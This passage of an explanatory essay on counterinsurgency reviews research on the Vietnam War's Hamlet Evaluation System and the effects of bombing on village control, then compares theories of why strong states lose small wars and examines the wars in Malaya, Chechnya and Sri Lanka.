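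The security figures are the most reassuring, but they are less reliable than they appear. Advisers got much of their information from hamlet chiefs and other government officials, so advisers and chiefs may have agreed because they were repeating each other. The analysts based their grades on the same interviews with chiefs and villagers. The students could not safely visit any hamlet graded E or held by the Viet Cong.

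The advisers' grades had almost no relation to what villagers reported, partly because villagers could speak to only 16 of the 35 topics on the form. Averaging also hid disagreement. If two villagers' answers earned a D, one a C and two a B, the hamlet got a C. Still, this is a poor result for a system that officials used to judge whether they were winning people over. The HES could track whether guerrillas were operating near a hamlet, but it was much worse at showing what the people there thought of their government.

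### Control, information and violence

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas later developed a theory of why control mattered so much. An army fighting guerrillas needs to know who they are, and mostly it has to learn this from their neighbours. A farmer who informs on a guerrilla risks his life if the guerrilla's friends can come back that night, so he will usually talk only if the army controls his village firmly enough to protect him. The information that comes with control allows selective violence, which is aimed at people for what they have done. This deters people from joining the insurgency, because they can expect to be left alone if they stay out of it.

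An army that doesn't know who is helping the guerrillas can only use indiscriminate violence, attacking places or groups rather than individuals. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, point out that when a farmer is about as likely to die whether or not he helps the guerrillas, staying neutral has lost its main advantage. If the guerrillas can offer him some protection, joining them may be safer.

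Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) used the HES data to test part of this in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*. They found that the Viet Cong used selective violence mainly where they had more control than the government but not full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas the Viet Cong dominated most. The most contested places saw less of either kind, as one would expect if nobody there dared to inform.

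The theory also implies that if a machine could identify guerrillas without help from their neighbours, an army could use selective violence before it controlled a village. The army would still need people on the ground to protect the villagers from any guerrillas who were left.

### What bombing did to control

The effect of bombing is hard to measure because the Americans mostly bombed places where the war was already going badly for them. In 1969, aircraft struck near hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as near hamlets under full government control. If bombed hamlets were later in Viet Cong hands, the reason might only be that the Viet Cong were already strong there before the bombing.

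Kocher and colleagues dealt with this by comparing hamlets that had started out alike. They took the July 1969 HES ratings of Viet Cong military activity around more than 10,000 hamlets, checked which hamlets had an airstrike within two kilometres in September, and compared the ratings with those from December. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of the bombed ones were still fully controlled in December, against 51 per cent of the others. Among those under moderate Viet Cong control, about 39 per cent of the bombed hamlets had improved to contested or better, against 50 per cent of the others.

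The gap remained when the researchers controlled for terrain, population, wealth and Viet Cong strength in the surrounding district, and when they matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. An unmeasured difference could still explain it. Pilots may have known that a hamlet was about to get worse, or ground troops may have behaved differently in the bombed hamlets. The researchers considered the second possibility implausible but had no data on ground operations to test it.

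They also tried a more ambitious method, using each hamlet's ratings in July and August to predict its bombing in September. This works only if, after accounting for the September rating, the earlier ratings had no other link to control in December. Dell and Querubin think this unlikely, and the results support their doubt. One version of the estimate implies that bombing moved a hamlet 9 points on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. The simple before-and-after comparisons are more believable.

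Dell and Querubin found a better test in how the scores were rounded. The Air Force used the final HES grades as one of several factors in planning strikes. A hamlet that scored 4.49 on a topic got a B for it, while one that scored 4.50 got an A, and that could change the final grade. Planners could therefore see one of two nearly identical hamlets as less secure. The computer never printed the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them from data tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit against IBM, and from probability tables they found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington.

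In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average share was 28 per cent. The two groups had been bombed and attacked about equally before they were graded. During the 1969 trial, when the computer produced grades but planners did not receive them, falling below a threshold made no difference. A lower grade also did not immediately bring in more ground troops. The rounding therefore comes close to a random experiment in bombing.

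The next table shows the estimated effect of going from no strikes over the rest of the American war to the average rate, which was strikes in about a quarter of months.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on the hamlet in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
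| Village government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

Village guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so the first row suggests that bombing produced new recruits and did not just draw in fighters from elsewhere. Strikes also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and brought more strikes.

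The direction of these effects is much more certain than their size. Given the margin of error, the effect on guerrilla squads could be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. Taken literally, the second row means that the Viet Cong would have had almost no political organisation in these hamlets without bombing, which is hard to believe, so the true effects were probably smaller. The method also measures only the effects of strikes that depended on a marginal grade, not those that planners ordered because they had good intelligence about a target. About four-fifths of the hamlets were near the line between A and B or between B and C, so the results mostly concern fairly secure places. Kocher and colleagues' comparisons are less rigorous, but they include the Viet Cong strongholds and show effects in the same direction.

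In Chechnya, by contrast, the political scientist Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling of villages reduced later insurgent attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggest that villagers may have found it easier to pressure the Chechen rebels, who organised locally, than the Viet Cong, who could draw on a national organisation and North Vietnam. Whether indiscriminate violence backfires may therefore depend on whether the people it strikes can influence the insurgents. Kocher and colleagues also note that a fall in attacks does not always mean that insurgents have lost control.

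### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared the Army's way of fighting with the Marines'. The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the one just south of it. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large sweeps. The Marines put more weight on small units that lived in villages alongside local militia, and on schools and medical care. According to the military historian Austin Long, whom Dell and Querubin cite, when the Army took over some Marine districts in 1967, it produced refugees five times as fast as the Marines had. It fired 88 per cent of its artillery rounds there at areas where the enemy might be, without a specific target.

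The study covered 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the two regions. On the Marine side, an armed Viet Cong presence was 56 percentage points less likely, Viet Cong attacks on hamlets were 48 points less likely, and schooling and health care were better. But the Viet Cong's political organisation was equally active on both sides, in nearly nine out of ten hamlets.

This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding because there is only one boundary and the two services differed in other ways, such as how often they rotated officers out of combat. People in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans, but the surveys reached so few hamlets near the boundary that this figure relies on places up to 100 kilometres away. The Marines' methods seem to have made villages safer, but there is no sign that they dislodged the shadow government.

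### Vietnamization and the fall of Saigon

Nixon began bringing American troops home in 1969 while training and equipping the South Vietnamese to replace them, a policy he called Vietnamization. In its first big test, in February 1971, South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, with American air support but no American ground troops. They retreated within weeks after heavy losses.

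On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam attacked on three fronts with regular divisions, tanks and heavy artillery. By then fewer than 100,000 American troops remained, very few of them in combat units. The South lost the city of Quang Tri, near the border with the North, but retook it in September. It held the towns of Kontum and An Loc. South Vietnamese soldiers did almost all the fighting on the ground, supported by American advisers and massive American bombing. Massed troops and tanks were much easier to hit from the air than guerrillas had been.

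The Paris accords of January 1973 gave the Americans a ceasefire, the return of their prisoners and 60 days to leave. They did not require North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South, where it had perhaps 150,000. Nixon privately promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would respond with force if Hanoi broke the agreement. That summer Congress banned further American combat in Indochina. American military aid fell from about $2.3 billion in the 1973 fiscal year to about $1 billion in 1974 and $700 million in 1975, while rising oil prices and inflation reduced what the money could buy.

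North Vietnamese forces took Phuoc Long province, north of Saigon, in January 1975, and the United States did not respond. In March they captured Ban Me Thuot in the Central Highlands. Thieu then ordered his army to abandon most of the highlands with almost no preparation, and the retreat became a rout. Da Nang, South Vietnam's second-largest city, fell at the end of the month with little fighting, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

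### Was it a lost victory?

Lewis Sorley, a retired Army officer, argued in *A Better War* (1999) that Abrams and his colleagues had essentially won the war in the countryside by late 1970, and that the United States then gave up that victory by abandoning its ally. Like Sorley, Summers denied that the insurgency had won the war. He agreed that conventional attack had destroyed South Vietnam, but he thought the Army had worried too much about guerrillas and should have concentrated on keeping North Vietnam's army out.

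Good evidence supports that denial. The Viet Cong's autumn campaign of 1969 achieved little, and captured communist documents show frustration at the government's progress in the villages. By 1971 most hamlets were under government control, according to the HES ratings. The offensives of 1972 and 1975 depended on regular troops and tanks, and neither set off a popular uprising. Kocher and colleagues say their findings are consistent with Sorley's view that pacification worked better after Tet than most people thought at the time. They attribute this to a shift away from indiscriminate violence, though they tested only the harm done by bombing, not the benefits of occupying hamlets.

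The insurgency was not beaten. In Dell and Querubin's data for 1970 to 1972, the Viet Cong were still extorting money or goods from people in 27 per cent of hamlets on average. But they had become too weak to overthrow the government on their own, which is probably why Hanoi turned to conventional invasion.

Critics of Sorley reply that Saigon could not survive without American support. Their best evidence is 1972, when the South Vietnamese army held with the help of American bombers. In 1975 it faced a similar attack without them. The aid cuts grounded aircraft and left artillery short of shells, but they do not fully explain the defeat, because South Vietnam still had about a million men under arms on paper, and many units broke up before they ran out of ammunition. Thieu's order to leave the highlands did at least as much harm, as did officers who deserted their men and soldiers who left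 their units to rescue their families.

American bombers helped stop the 1972 offensive and might well have stopped the one in 1975. North Vietnam could then have rebuilt its army and tried again, as it did after 1972. South Korea survived next to a hostile neighbour after the Korean War, but American troops stayed there for decades. Pacification had not made South Vietnam able to survive on its own by the time the last American combat troops left.

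## Explanations of why strong states lose, 1975 to 2007

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) appeared three months before Saigon fell and treated the American failure in Vietnam as one of a series. Since 1945 France had lost Indochina and Algeria, the Netherlands had lost Indonesia, and Britain had left Cyprus and Aden, in each case after fighting local nationalists whose forces were far weaker. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000, but lost in 1954 with nearly 200,000 troops there. Mack thought the cause of such defeats was unequal stakes. Over the next three decades scholars disagreed about whether he was right or whether the cause was strategy, democracy or the kind of aim the strong side had chosen.

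### Unequal stakes

Mack started from the fact that insurgents in a distant country cannot invade their enemy's homeland. The strong state can replace any soldiers they kill, so the insurgents can win only if its government loses the political ability to keep sending more. The strong state's army is already in the insurgents' country. In Mack's terms, the war is "total" for the weak side, which is fighting for survival, and "limited" for the strong side.

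In a total war, a government puts the fighting ahead of everything else, but in a limited war it has to compete for men and money with people who want them for other purposes. This matters little at first, because nearly everyone expects a quick victory. If the war drags on, taxes and casualties rise, the government may need conscripts, and people who see no threat to their own country start asking what the sacrifice is for. The quarrel over the war then crowds out the government's other plans. Soldiers also question the sacrifice, and Mack pointed to the mutinies, desertions and murders of officers among American troops in the last years in Vietnam.

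He separated the direct costs of war, such as dead soldiers and destroyed equipment, from the indirect costs, which are psychological and political. Direct costs matter to the insurgents' strategy only when they turn into indirect ones. The strong side must also choose between spreading its troops out to control territory, which makes small units easy to attack, and concentrating them, which leaves villages unguarded. More troops would solve this problem but increase opposition at home.

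Algeria was Mack's best example. In 1957 French paratroopers used torture and mass arrests to destroy the Algiers network of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. The FLN never regained the military initiative, and France eventually had 400,000 men in the country. Yet by 1962 President Charles de Gaulle had granted all the rebels' original demands, with the support of most French voters. Mack thought the majority had turned against the war mainly because of its cost to France, although reports of torture also helped to mobilise opposition.

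The case of Portugal came closer to testing the theory. Portugal was a dictatorship fighting three colonial wars in Africa, and public protest could not force it to stop. Mack argued that a dictatorship would have the same disputes over resources, but within the ruling elite. After he finished the article, but before it was printed, Portuguese officers overthrew their government, and the new one gave up its claim to the colonies.

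The Soviet Union is harder to fit into Mack's theory. It crushed uprisings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, although neither country could have invaded it. Mack replied that local resistance had collapsed too quickly for opposition to develop in Moscow, and that the Soviet Union had a strong security interest in both countries. Both points are reasonable, but the theory becomes very difficult to disprove if an analyst can revise the strong side's stake upwards whenever it wins. Mack conceded that no model could account for every such war. He also drew mostly on wars that the insurgents had won. He found that every one of those wars had bitterly divided the strong country, but a fair test would also check how often wars that the strong side won had done the same.

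### Matching strategies

Ivan Arreguín-Toft compiled a much larger set of cases in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the strong side's figure, because a great power usually has commitments elsewhere, and called a war asymmetric if the result was still at least five times the weak side's figure. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers. After halving the American figure, the ratio of power is about 50 to 1.

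Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives the results for wars from 1800 to 1999.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weak side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The strong side won more than 70 per cent of these wars overall, so greater power clearly helps. The rise in weak-side victories doesn't mean that insurgents won half their wars after 1950, because the 2001 article counted stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as losses for the strong side. It also counted as a weak-side victory the Six-Day War of 1967, a conventional war that Israel, the weak side by this measure, won in less than a week. Arreguín-Toft (2007), in *Obstacles to enduring peace in asymmetric conflicts*, allowed that part of the trend might come from a change in what people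 mean by victory. A nineteenth-century empire was considered to have won if it burned some villages and extracted a treaty, but by 2000 most people would also have asked what sort of government it left behind.

He had three objections to Mack. First, a state's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about a war, because strong states often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 partly to protect the sea route to India, and American leaders came to believe that their credibility everywhere depended on defending South Vietnam. Second, Mack's argument requires a war long enough for political opposition to build up, but unequal stakes cannot explain why some asymmetric wars last for years and others end in weeks. Third, if a given gap in power always produces the same gap in resolve, weak sides should have won about as often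 in 1850 as in 1950, which they did not.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation was that outcomes depend on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking or blocking its armed forces, while an indirect strategy tries to destroy its will to fight. The weak side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the strong side through what he called "barbarism", the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians. He counted some bombing campaigns as barbarism, including Rolling Thunder.

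| Strong side's strategy | Weak side's strategy | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong side |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak side |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak side |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong side |

A weak side that uses the same approach as its enemy has no protection from the enemy's greater strength and should lose quickly. If it uses a different approach, it can avoid that strength and prolong the war, and the delay produces the political opposition that Mack described. In effect, Arreguín-Toft kept Mack's mechanism but limited it to wars in which the two sides' approaches differ. He attributed the trend to what each side learned after 1945. The major powers built armies for a tank war in Europe, while insurgents from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China, so mismatches became more common.

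Weak sides won 24 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach and 63 per cent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average, and opposite-approach wars 4.9 years. Both findings fit the theory. The gap in win rates was wider among the separate phases of wars than among whole wars, with weak sides winning 23 per cent of same-approach phases and 78 per cent of opposite-approach ones.

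The list of cases at the end of the 2001 article gives the theory less support. It includes only 22 opposite-approach wars in two centuries, and the strong side failed to win 14 of them. The strong side also failed to win 23 of the listed wars that began in 1950 or later. Seven of those 23 were opposite-approach wars, 12 were same-approach wars, and four have no strategy recorded. Under the theory, the strong side should have won the 12 same-approach wars, which include Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The list also puts Vietnam in this group, although a footnote in the article classes it as an opposite-approach war. Even if the footnote is right, opposite approaches can account for only a minority of the strong side's failures since 1950.

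Arreguín-Toft's categories are also somewhat circular. He classed a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast considerable doubt on whether the bombing worked. A clearly successful campaign could not have met this criterion, so it is unsurprising that bombing classed as barbarism tended to fail.

Still, Arreguín-Toft's account of delay matches what happened in Vietnam, where the communists decided when most of the fighting took place. If he is right, a strong state could win more often by choosing a better strategy. He recommended training more special forces for counterinsurgency and warning the public to expect a long war. He thought brutality could defeat guerrillas but would ruin any attempt to govern them afterwards.

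### Democracies and small wars

Many of the strong states that lost after 1945 were democracies. Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) argued that democracy helped cause such defeats, based on the cases of France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. A democratic government fighting a war that isn't about national survival can reduce its own casualties by relying on firepower, but this kills more civilians than sending infantry would. Part of the educated middle class rejects both the casualties and the brutality, and in a democracy it has enough influence to end the war. On this account, an authoritarian state has an advantage because it is free to choose how brutally and how long it fights.

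Caverley (2010), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, compared the records of the two kinds of state.

| | Democracies won | Non-democracies won |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths, 1816–1990 | 62% | 40% |
| Interventions against insurgencies abroad, 1808–2002 | 47% | 58% |

Democracies seem to lose their usual advantage when they fight insurgents. They were no more likely than other states to be defeated, but they fought to a draw much more often. Caverley also cites Jason Lyall, who found that democracy had little independent effect once he accounted for democracies' more heavily mechanised armies and their greater tendency to choose to fight abroad. Dictatorships have lost too, including Portugal in Africa and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

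Caverley's main objection was that Merom could explain why democracies fight these wars badly, but not why they fight them at all. A government that knows its voters will accept neither casualties nor brutality should avoid such wars. Instead, democracies have become more willing to intervene. Caverley's later book, *Democratic Militarism*, reports that they took part in less than 15 per cent of new military interventions between 1960 and 1989, but in 30 of the 69 new conflicts between 2000 and 2009.

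His answer was that the average voter doesn't pay the full price of a war. An army can replace soldiers with aircraft, artillery and other equipment, and the rich pay most of the taxes that buy it. In 2005 the richest fifth of Americans paid 69 per cent of federal taxes and the middle fifth paid 9 per cent. A middle-income voter therefore prefers an expensive war fought with machines to a cheaper one fought with conscripts, even if the machines are less likely to win it. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Drivers with theft insurance, for example, may be less careful about where they park.

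Polls from the Vietnam War offer some support for the idea that the government was spending money to spare lives. In June 1965 about 80 per cent of Americans doubted or were unsure that air power alone could stop North Vietnamese infiltration, yet 58 per cent wanted the bombing of the North to continue, and only 23 per cent wanted to carry the ground war there. In a 1967 poll, 31 per cent named casualties or killing among the things that troubled them most about the war, and 7 per cent named its financial cost. But of the 44 per cent who said the war had affected their own lives, more mentioned inflation than casualties.

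American leaders acknowledged this trade-off. McNamara told a journalist early in the war that the American approach was "expensive in dollars, but cheap in life". In March 1965, the month Rolling Thunder began, Johnson told Senator Richard Russell that "Airplanes ain't worth a damn". Caverley uses such remarks to argue that the administration understood the weaknesses of its strategy and chose it anyway because the public would tolerate it. If he is right, the Army's preference for firepower was not the main problem, and better military advice would have made less difference than Westmoreland's critics have assumed.

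The evidence that income shaped these preferences is weaker. Caverley found little difference between rich and poor in their approval of American strategy. Richer people who opposed a tax increase were less likely to change their minds when they heard it would pay for the war, and they were somewhat less keen on replacing the draft system with a lottery. Both differences were in the direction he expected but small, and the lottery difference fell just short of statistical significance. Voters may have preferred bombing because they did not want Americans to die, whoever paid for the bombs.

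Under either version, any technology that replaces soldiers would reduce the burden of a small war on most voters without necessarily making the war easier to win, so a democracy might start more wars that it goes on to lose.

### Casualties and public support

In work published in the early 1970s, John Mueller, who later studied North Vietnam's breaking point, tried to measure that of the United States. He compared polls taken during the Korean and Vietnam wars with the number of Americans killed, wounded or missing by the date of each poll. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties rose tenfold. The change in support between two polls, in percentage points, was therefore about −15 × log₁₀(later total casualties ÷ earlier total casualties).

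Suppose 60 per cent of the public supports a war when casualties reach 10,000. At 20,000, support will have fallen by 15 × log₁₀(2), or 4.5 points, to 55.5 per cent. At 100,000 it will be 45 per cent, and another 10,000 casualties will reduce it by only 0.6 points. People who are easily put off turn against the war early, leaving more committed supporters. By the same arithmetic, a technology that prevented nine out of ten American casualties would have raised support by 15 points at any given date. That might have kept a majority behind the Vietnam War for longer, but it would not have made the war popular.

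The relation described two wars well, but cumulative casualties can only go up, so anything else that grows during a war, such as boredom or disbelief in official promises, would fit a steady decline in support nearly as well. The same number of casualties also doesn't always reduce support by the same amount. Patricia Sullivan found in a 2008 study, summarised in the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, that worry about the consequences of withdrawing can affect the public's willingness to continue more than worry about the consequences of fighting. Before a war, people preferred operations without ground troops. Once an intervention had begun, they were more likely to support continuing it if more than 10,000 ground troops were already there. Sending ground troops may therefore make it somewhat easier for a government to continue a war, even if voters would have opposed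 sending them at the start.

### What the strong side wants

Sullivan thought her predecessors had paid too little attention to what the strong side was trying to achieve. In a 2007 article, *War Aims and War Outcomes*, she placed political aims on a scale from brute force to compliance. A state can achieve brute-force aims, such as seizing territory or removing a regime, by force alone. It achieves compliance aims only if the other side, or its population, changes its behaviour. Expelling the Iraqi army from Kuwait in 1991 was a brute-force aim, while getting Iraqis to accept a new government after 2003 was a compliance aim.

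How much military strength and tolerance for losses matter depends on where a war aim falls on this scale. A much stronger army can take a city whether or not the defenders are willing to die for it, and its commanders can estimate their losses fairly well by comparing the two forces. If the aim is to make people stop supporting an insurgency, the attacker's losses depend on how much those people will endure before they give in, which the attacker cannot observe beforehand and is likely to misjudge. Strong states then withdraw when success turns out to require greater losses than they are willing to accept, even though their armies could continue.

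Sullivan's data covered 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The strong side failed to achieve its objective in 39 per cent of them, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*. Her statistical model estimated the chance of success from the type of aim, whether the opponent was a state or an insurgent group, and whether either side had allies. It was right in 80 per cent of the cases, 19 percentage points better than always predicting that the strong side would succeed.

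The model's estimates for particular wars show how much the aim mattered:

| War | Estimated chance that the strong side would succeed |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93% |
| Iraq, to remove Saddam Hussein's regime | Almost 70% |
| Iraq, to maintain the new government | Just under 26% |
| Soviet war in Afghanistan | 7% |

The two Iraq figures differ mainly because the American aim had changed. The army was the same, but after Saddam's fall the United States was trying to keep a new government in power over a population that did not support it. The model also estimated that the war would last ten years, and American forces left in 2011, after almost nine.

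In related work on how uncertainty affects interventions, Sullivan found that interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average and 75 per cent succeeded. Those that depended on compliance lasted 36 months, and the strong side achieved its main objective in fewer than half. The 2007 article put the failure rate for compliance aims higher, at almost two-thirds. The Scholars Strategy Network summary doesn't explain the difference, but in both results compliance aims failed much more often than brute-force aims.

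Sullivan's theory explains several facts that are hard to explain with the other theories. It explains how a strong state can win easily against an enemy with much to lose, as the American-led coalition did against Iraq in 1991, although many analysts had expected a hard war. It also does not require the strong state to be a democracy. It might explain part of Arreguín-Toft's trend if strong states since 1945 have fought more often to prop up governments and less often to annex land, but that would need a separate test.

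Caverley objected that a sensible government would know that compliance aims carry more risk and would allow for this before starting a war. Uncertainty explains why some wars cost more than expected, but not why governments would repeatedly underestimate the cost. Sullivan's theory needs a further reason, such as overconfidence, pressure from allies or Caverley's moral hazard, to explain why strong states keep choosing aims they usually fail to achieve.

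Aims can also change during a war, which complicates the classification. If the United States had left Iraq in May 2003 and the country had stayed quiet, the invasion would have been classified as a short, successful war with a brute-force aim. The insurgency gave Washington a compliance aim that it had not planned to pursue by force. Some of the gap between 75 per cent and under 50 per cent may therefore exist because states adopt harder aims after a war starts going badly. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since in Vietnam the United States needed Hanoi's compliance from the start.

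### A worked example of endurance

Mack and Sullivan both describe a contest over who gives up first. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. The number of years each side can last is the total losses it will tolerate divided by its losses per year.

Suppose the strong side loses 10 units a year and will tolerate a total loss of 100, so it can last 10 years. The weak side loses 60 units a year, six times as much, but it will tolerate a total loss of 1,000 because it is fighting for its own country, so it can last 16.7 years. The strong side therefore gives up first, even though it wins every battle by a wide margin.

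| Situation | Strong side can last | Weak side can last | Gives up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 years | 16.7 years | Strong side |
| Strong side doubles the damage it does | 10 years | 8.3 years | Weak side |
| Weak side responds by halving its exposure | 10 years | 16.7 years | Strong side |
| Strong side halves its own losses instead | 20 years | 16.7 years | Weak side |

Doubling the damage works only if the weak side cannot reduce its exposure, and North Vietnam could. Damage can also increase the weak side's tolerance. Arreguín-Toft thought anger at American bombing was one source of North Vietnam's resolve. If doubling the damage had also raised the weak side's tolerance from 1,000 to 1,300 units, the weak side could have lasted 10.8 years, and the strong side would again have given up first.

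Halving the strong side's own losses looks more dependable, because the weak side cannot undo it just by hiding. The weak side could look for new ways to inflict losses, perhaps by attacking the strong side's homeland or its allies. If it fails, the strong side outlasts it by more than three years.

This assumes that the strong side's losses end when the insurgents give up. Suppose instead that the host government cannot stand alone, and the strong side has to use 2 units a year to keep it in power. With its losses during the fighting halved to 5 units a year, the strong side has used 83.3 of its 100 units by the time the insurgents stop fighting. The remaining 16.7 units last another 8.3 years. In the 25th year after the war began, the strong side reaches its limit and withdraws, and the government falls.

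Reducing the holding cost to 1 unit a year would postpone this by another 8.3 years. Any annual cost above zero, if it never ends, will eventually add up to more than any fixed tolerance. The intervener can avoid this only if the host government becomes able to survive without it. Military superiority doesn't directly produce that ability, but it may give the government time to develop it.

The weakest assumption is that people add up losses over decades. Voters may care more about this year's losses, and if those are small enough, they may tolerate a commitment indefinitely. The United States has kept troops in South Korea since the 1950s with little opposition at home. But few of those troops die, and the South Korean government would not collapse if they left.

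## Irregular wars the stronger side won, 1948 to 2009

Mack drew mostly on wars that strong states had lost, as have most writers on Vietnam. But if unequal stakes or unpopular governments cause defeat, they should be absent or weaker in the wars the stronger side won. Britain defeated communist guerrillas in Malaya, Russia regained control of Chechnya in its second war there, and Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

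### Malaya

Malaya was a British colony of about 4.5 million people, 49 per cent Malay, 38 per cent Chinese and 12 per cent Indian. Britain declared an emergency there in 1948, after communist guerrillas began attacking mines and plantations. The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton, in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017), puts their peak strength at 5,000 to 10,000. They were mostly Chinese. Tin miners and rubber tappers who lived in squalid camps at the edge of the jungle gave them most of their food and money, often under threat. No foreign state supplied the guerrillas.

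The British moved these people out of the guerrillas' reach. Troops surrounded a settlement at dawn, rounded up the inhabitants, burned the houses and took everyone to a fenced and guarded "New Village". Between 1950 and 1960 the authorities moved more than 500,000 people, including about a quarter of the Chinese population. Guards searched villagers twice a day. In some areas shops could sell only cooked rice, which spoiled quickly in the heat and so was little use to a guerrilla in the jungle. The government also deported more than 31,000 people between 1948 and 1955.

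In October 1951 the communist leaders ordered their men to withdraw deeper into the jungle. Guerrilla incidents fell from an average of 507 a month in 1951 to 89 a month in 1954. By 1952 it took 7,000 man-hours of patrolling to see one insurgent.

Britain had been planning for Malayan independence since 1942. Its first scheme, in 1946, gave all residents equal rights, but Malay leaders feared losing power to the Chinese and Indians. In 1948 Britain replaced it with a federation that protected the Malay sultans and Malay dominance, while Chinese leaders received senior positions and a promise of wider citizenship later. Britain granted independence in 1957, meeting the communists' most popular demand, and most Malays had good reason to defend the new state.

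### Chechnya and Sri Lanka

Chechnya, a small republic in southern Russia, fought off the Russian army in a war that ended in 1996. Russia invaded again in 1999. Its artillery and aircraft wrecked Grozny, the capital, before troops took the city early in 2000. The rebels turned to ambushes and bombings, and Russian soldiers responded by sweeping through towns and villages and detaining thousands of men, many of whom never came home. Estimates of civilian deaths in the second war vary widely, and some reach 25,000.

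Moscow then handed much of the fighting to Chechens. It chose Akhmad Kadyrov to run the republic. He was a Muslim cleric who had fought against Russia in the first war, and he filled his militia with former rebels who had accepted an amnesty. After a bomb killed him in 2004, power passed to his son Ramzan, who became president in 2007. Moscow gave the younger Kadyrov money to rebuild and let him rule as he liked, including by torture and by burning the homes of rebels' families. It declared its operation over in 2009.

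Russia also bombed Grozny heavily and killed many civilians in the first war, so brutality alone cannot explain why it won the second. The Chechen militia probably contributed more to the victory. Lyall, who studied Russian shelling in Chechnya, also compared sweeps by Russian troops with sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens. Rebel attacks fell by about 40 per cent more after the Chechen sweeps, apparently because the Chechen units knew who the rebels were and could make believable threats against their families.

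In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers had fought since the 1970s for a separate state for the Tamil minority in the north and east. They were unusually strong for insurgents, with their own courts, taxes and small navy. In 1987 India sent tens of thousands of troops to enforce a peace agreement, and they were soon fighting the Tigers. The Sri Lankan government wanted the Indians gone so badly that it gave the Tigers weapons to use against them. India withdrew in 1990 after losing more than 1,000 soldiers.

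The Sri Lankan government eventually defeated the Tigers, which India had failed to do. In 2004 the Tigers' eastern commander broke away with several thousand fighters and later sided with the government. The government greatly enlarged its army, and in 2007 its navy sank the ships that supplied the Tigers with weapons. In January 2009 the army captured the Tigers' capital, then drove their remaining fighters and about 330,000 civilians onto a shrinking strip of coast. It killed their leader in May.

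A United Nations panel reported in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in those last months. It found credible allegations that the army had shelled hospitals and zones where it had told civilians to gather, and that the Tigers had shot people who tried to escape. The Tigers had also made themselves easier to destroy by defending territory against a larger army, instead of dispersing as the Viet Cong did.

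### RAND's 71 insurgencies

Three wars can illustrate an explanation but not test it. Paul, Clarke and colleagues (2013) attempted a test in *Paths to Victory*, a RAND Corporation study of all 71 insurgencies that began and ended between the Second World War and 2010. They divided each insurgency into as many as five phases and coded nearly 300 factors, such as whether the government was corrupt or the insurgents had a sanctuary.

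They left 12 wars out of their main analysis. One had no clear winner. They thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the others, whatever the government's army did. These included Algeria, French Indochina and Portugal's African wars. Leaving these out is reasonable in a study of military methods, but it removes many of the wars in which foreign rulers failed because the population would not accept them.

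Governments won 28 of the remaining 59 wars. Three things were present in every win, and no losing government managed all three:

- It substantially reduced the insurgents' supply of recruits, weapons, money, information and sanctuary.
- Both the government and its forces were committed to winning, as opposed to getting rich or avoiding combat.
- Its forces adapted when the insurgents changed their methods.

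Cutting the insurgents' supplies mattered more than popularity. In 14 wars, the government cut the insurgents' supplies but the insurgents kept their popular support, and the government won 12 of them. In three others, most people supported the government but the insurgents' supplies kept coming, and the government lost all three. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a government can win without gaining popular support.

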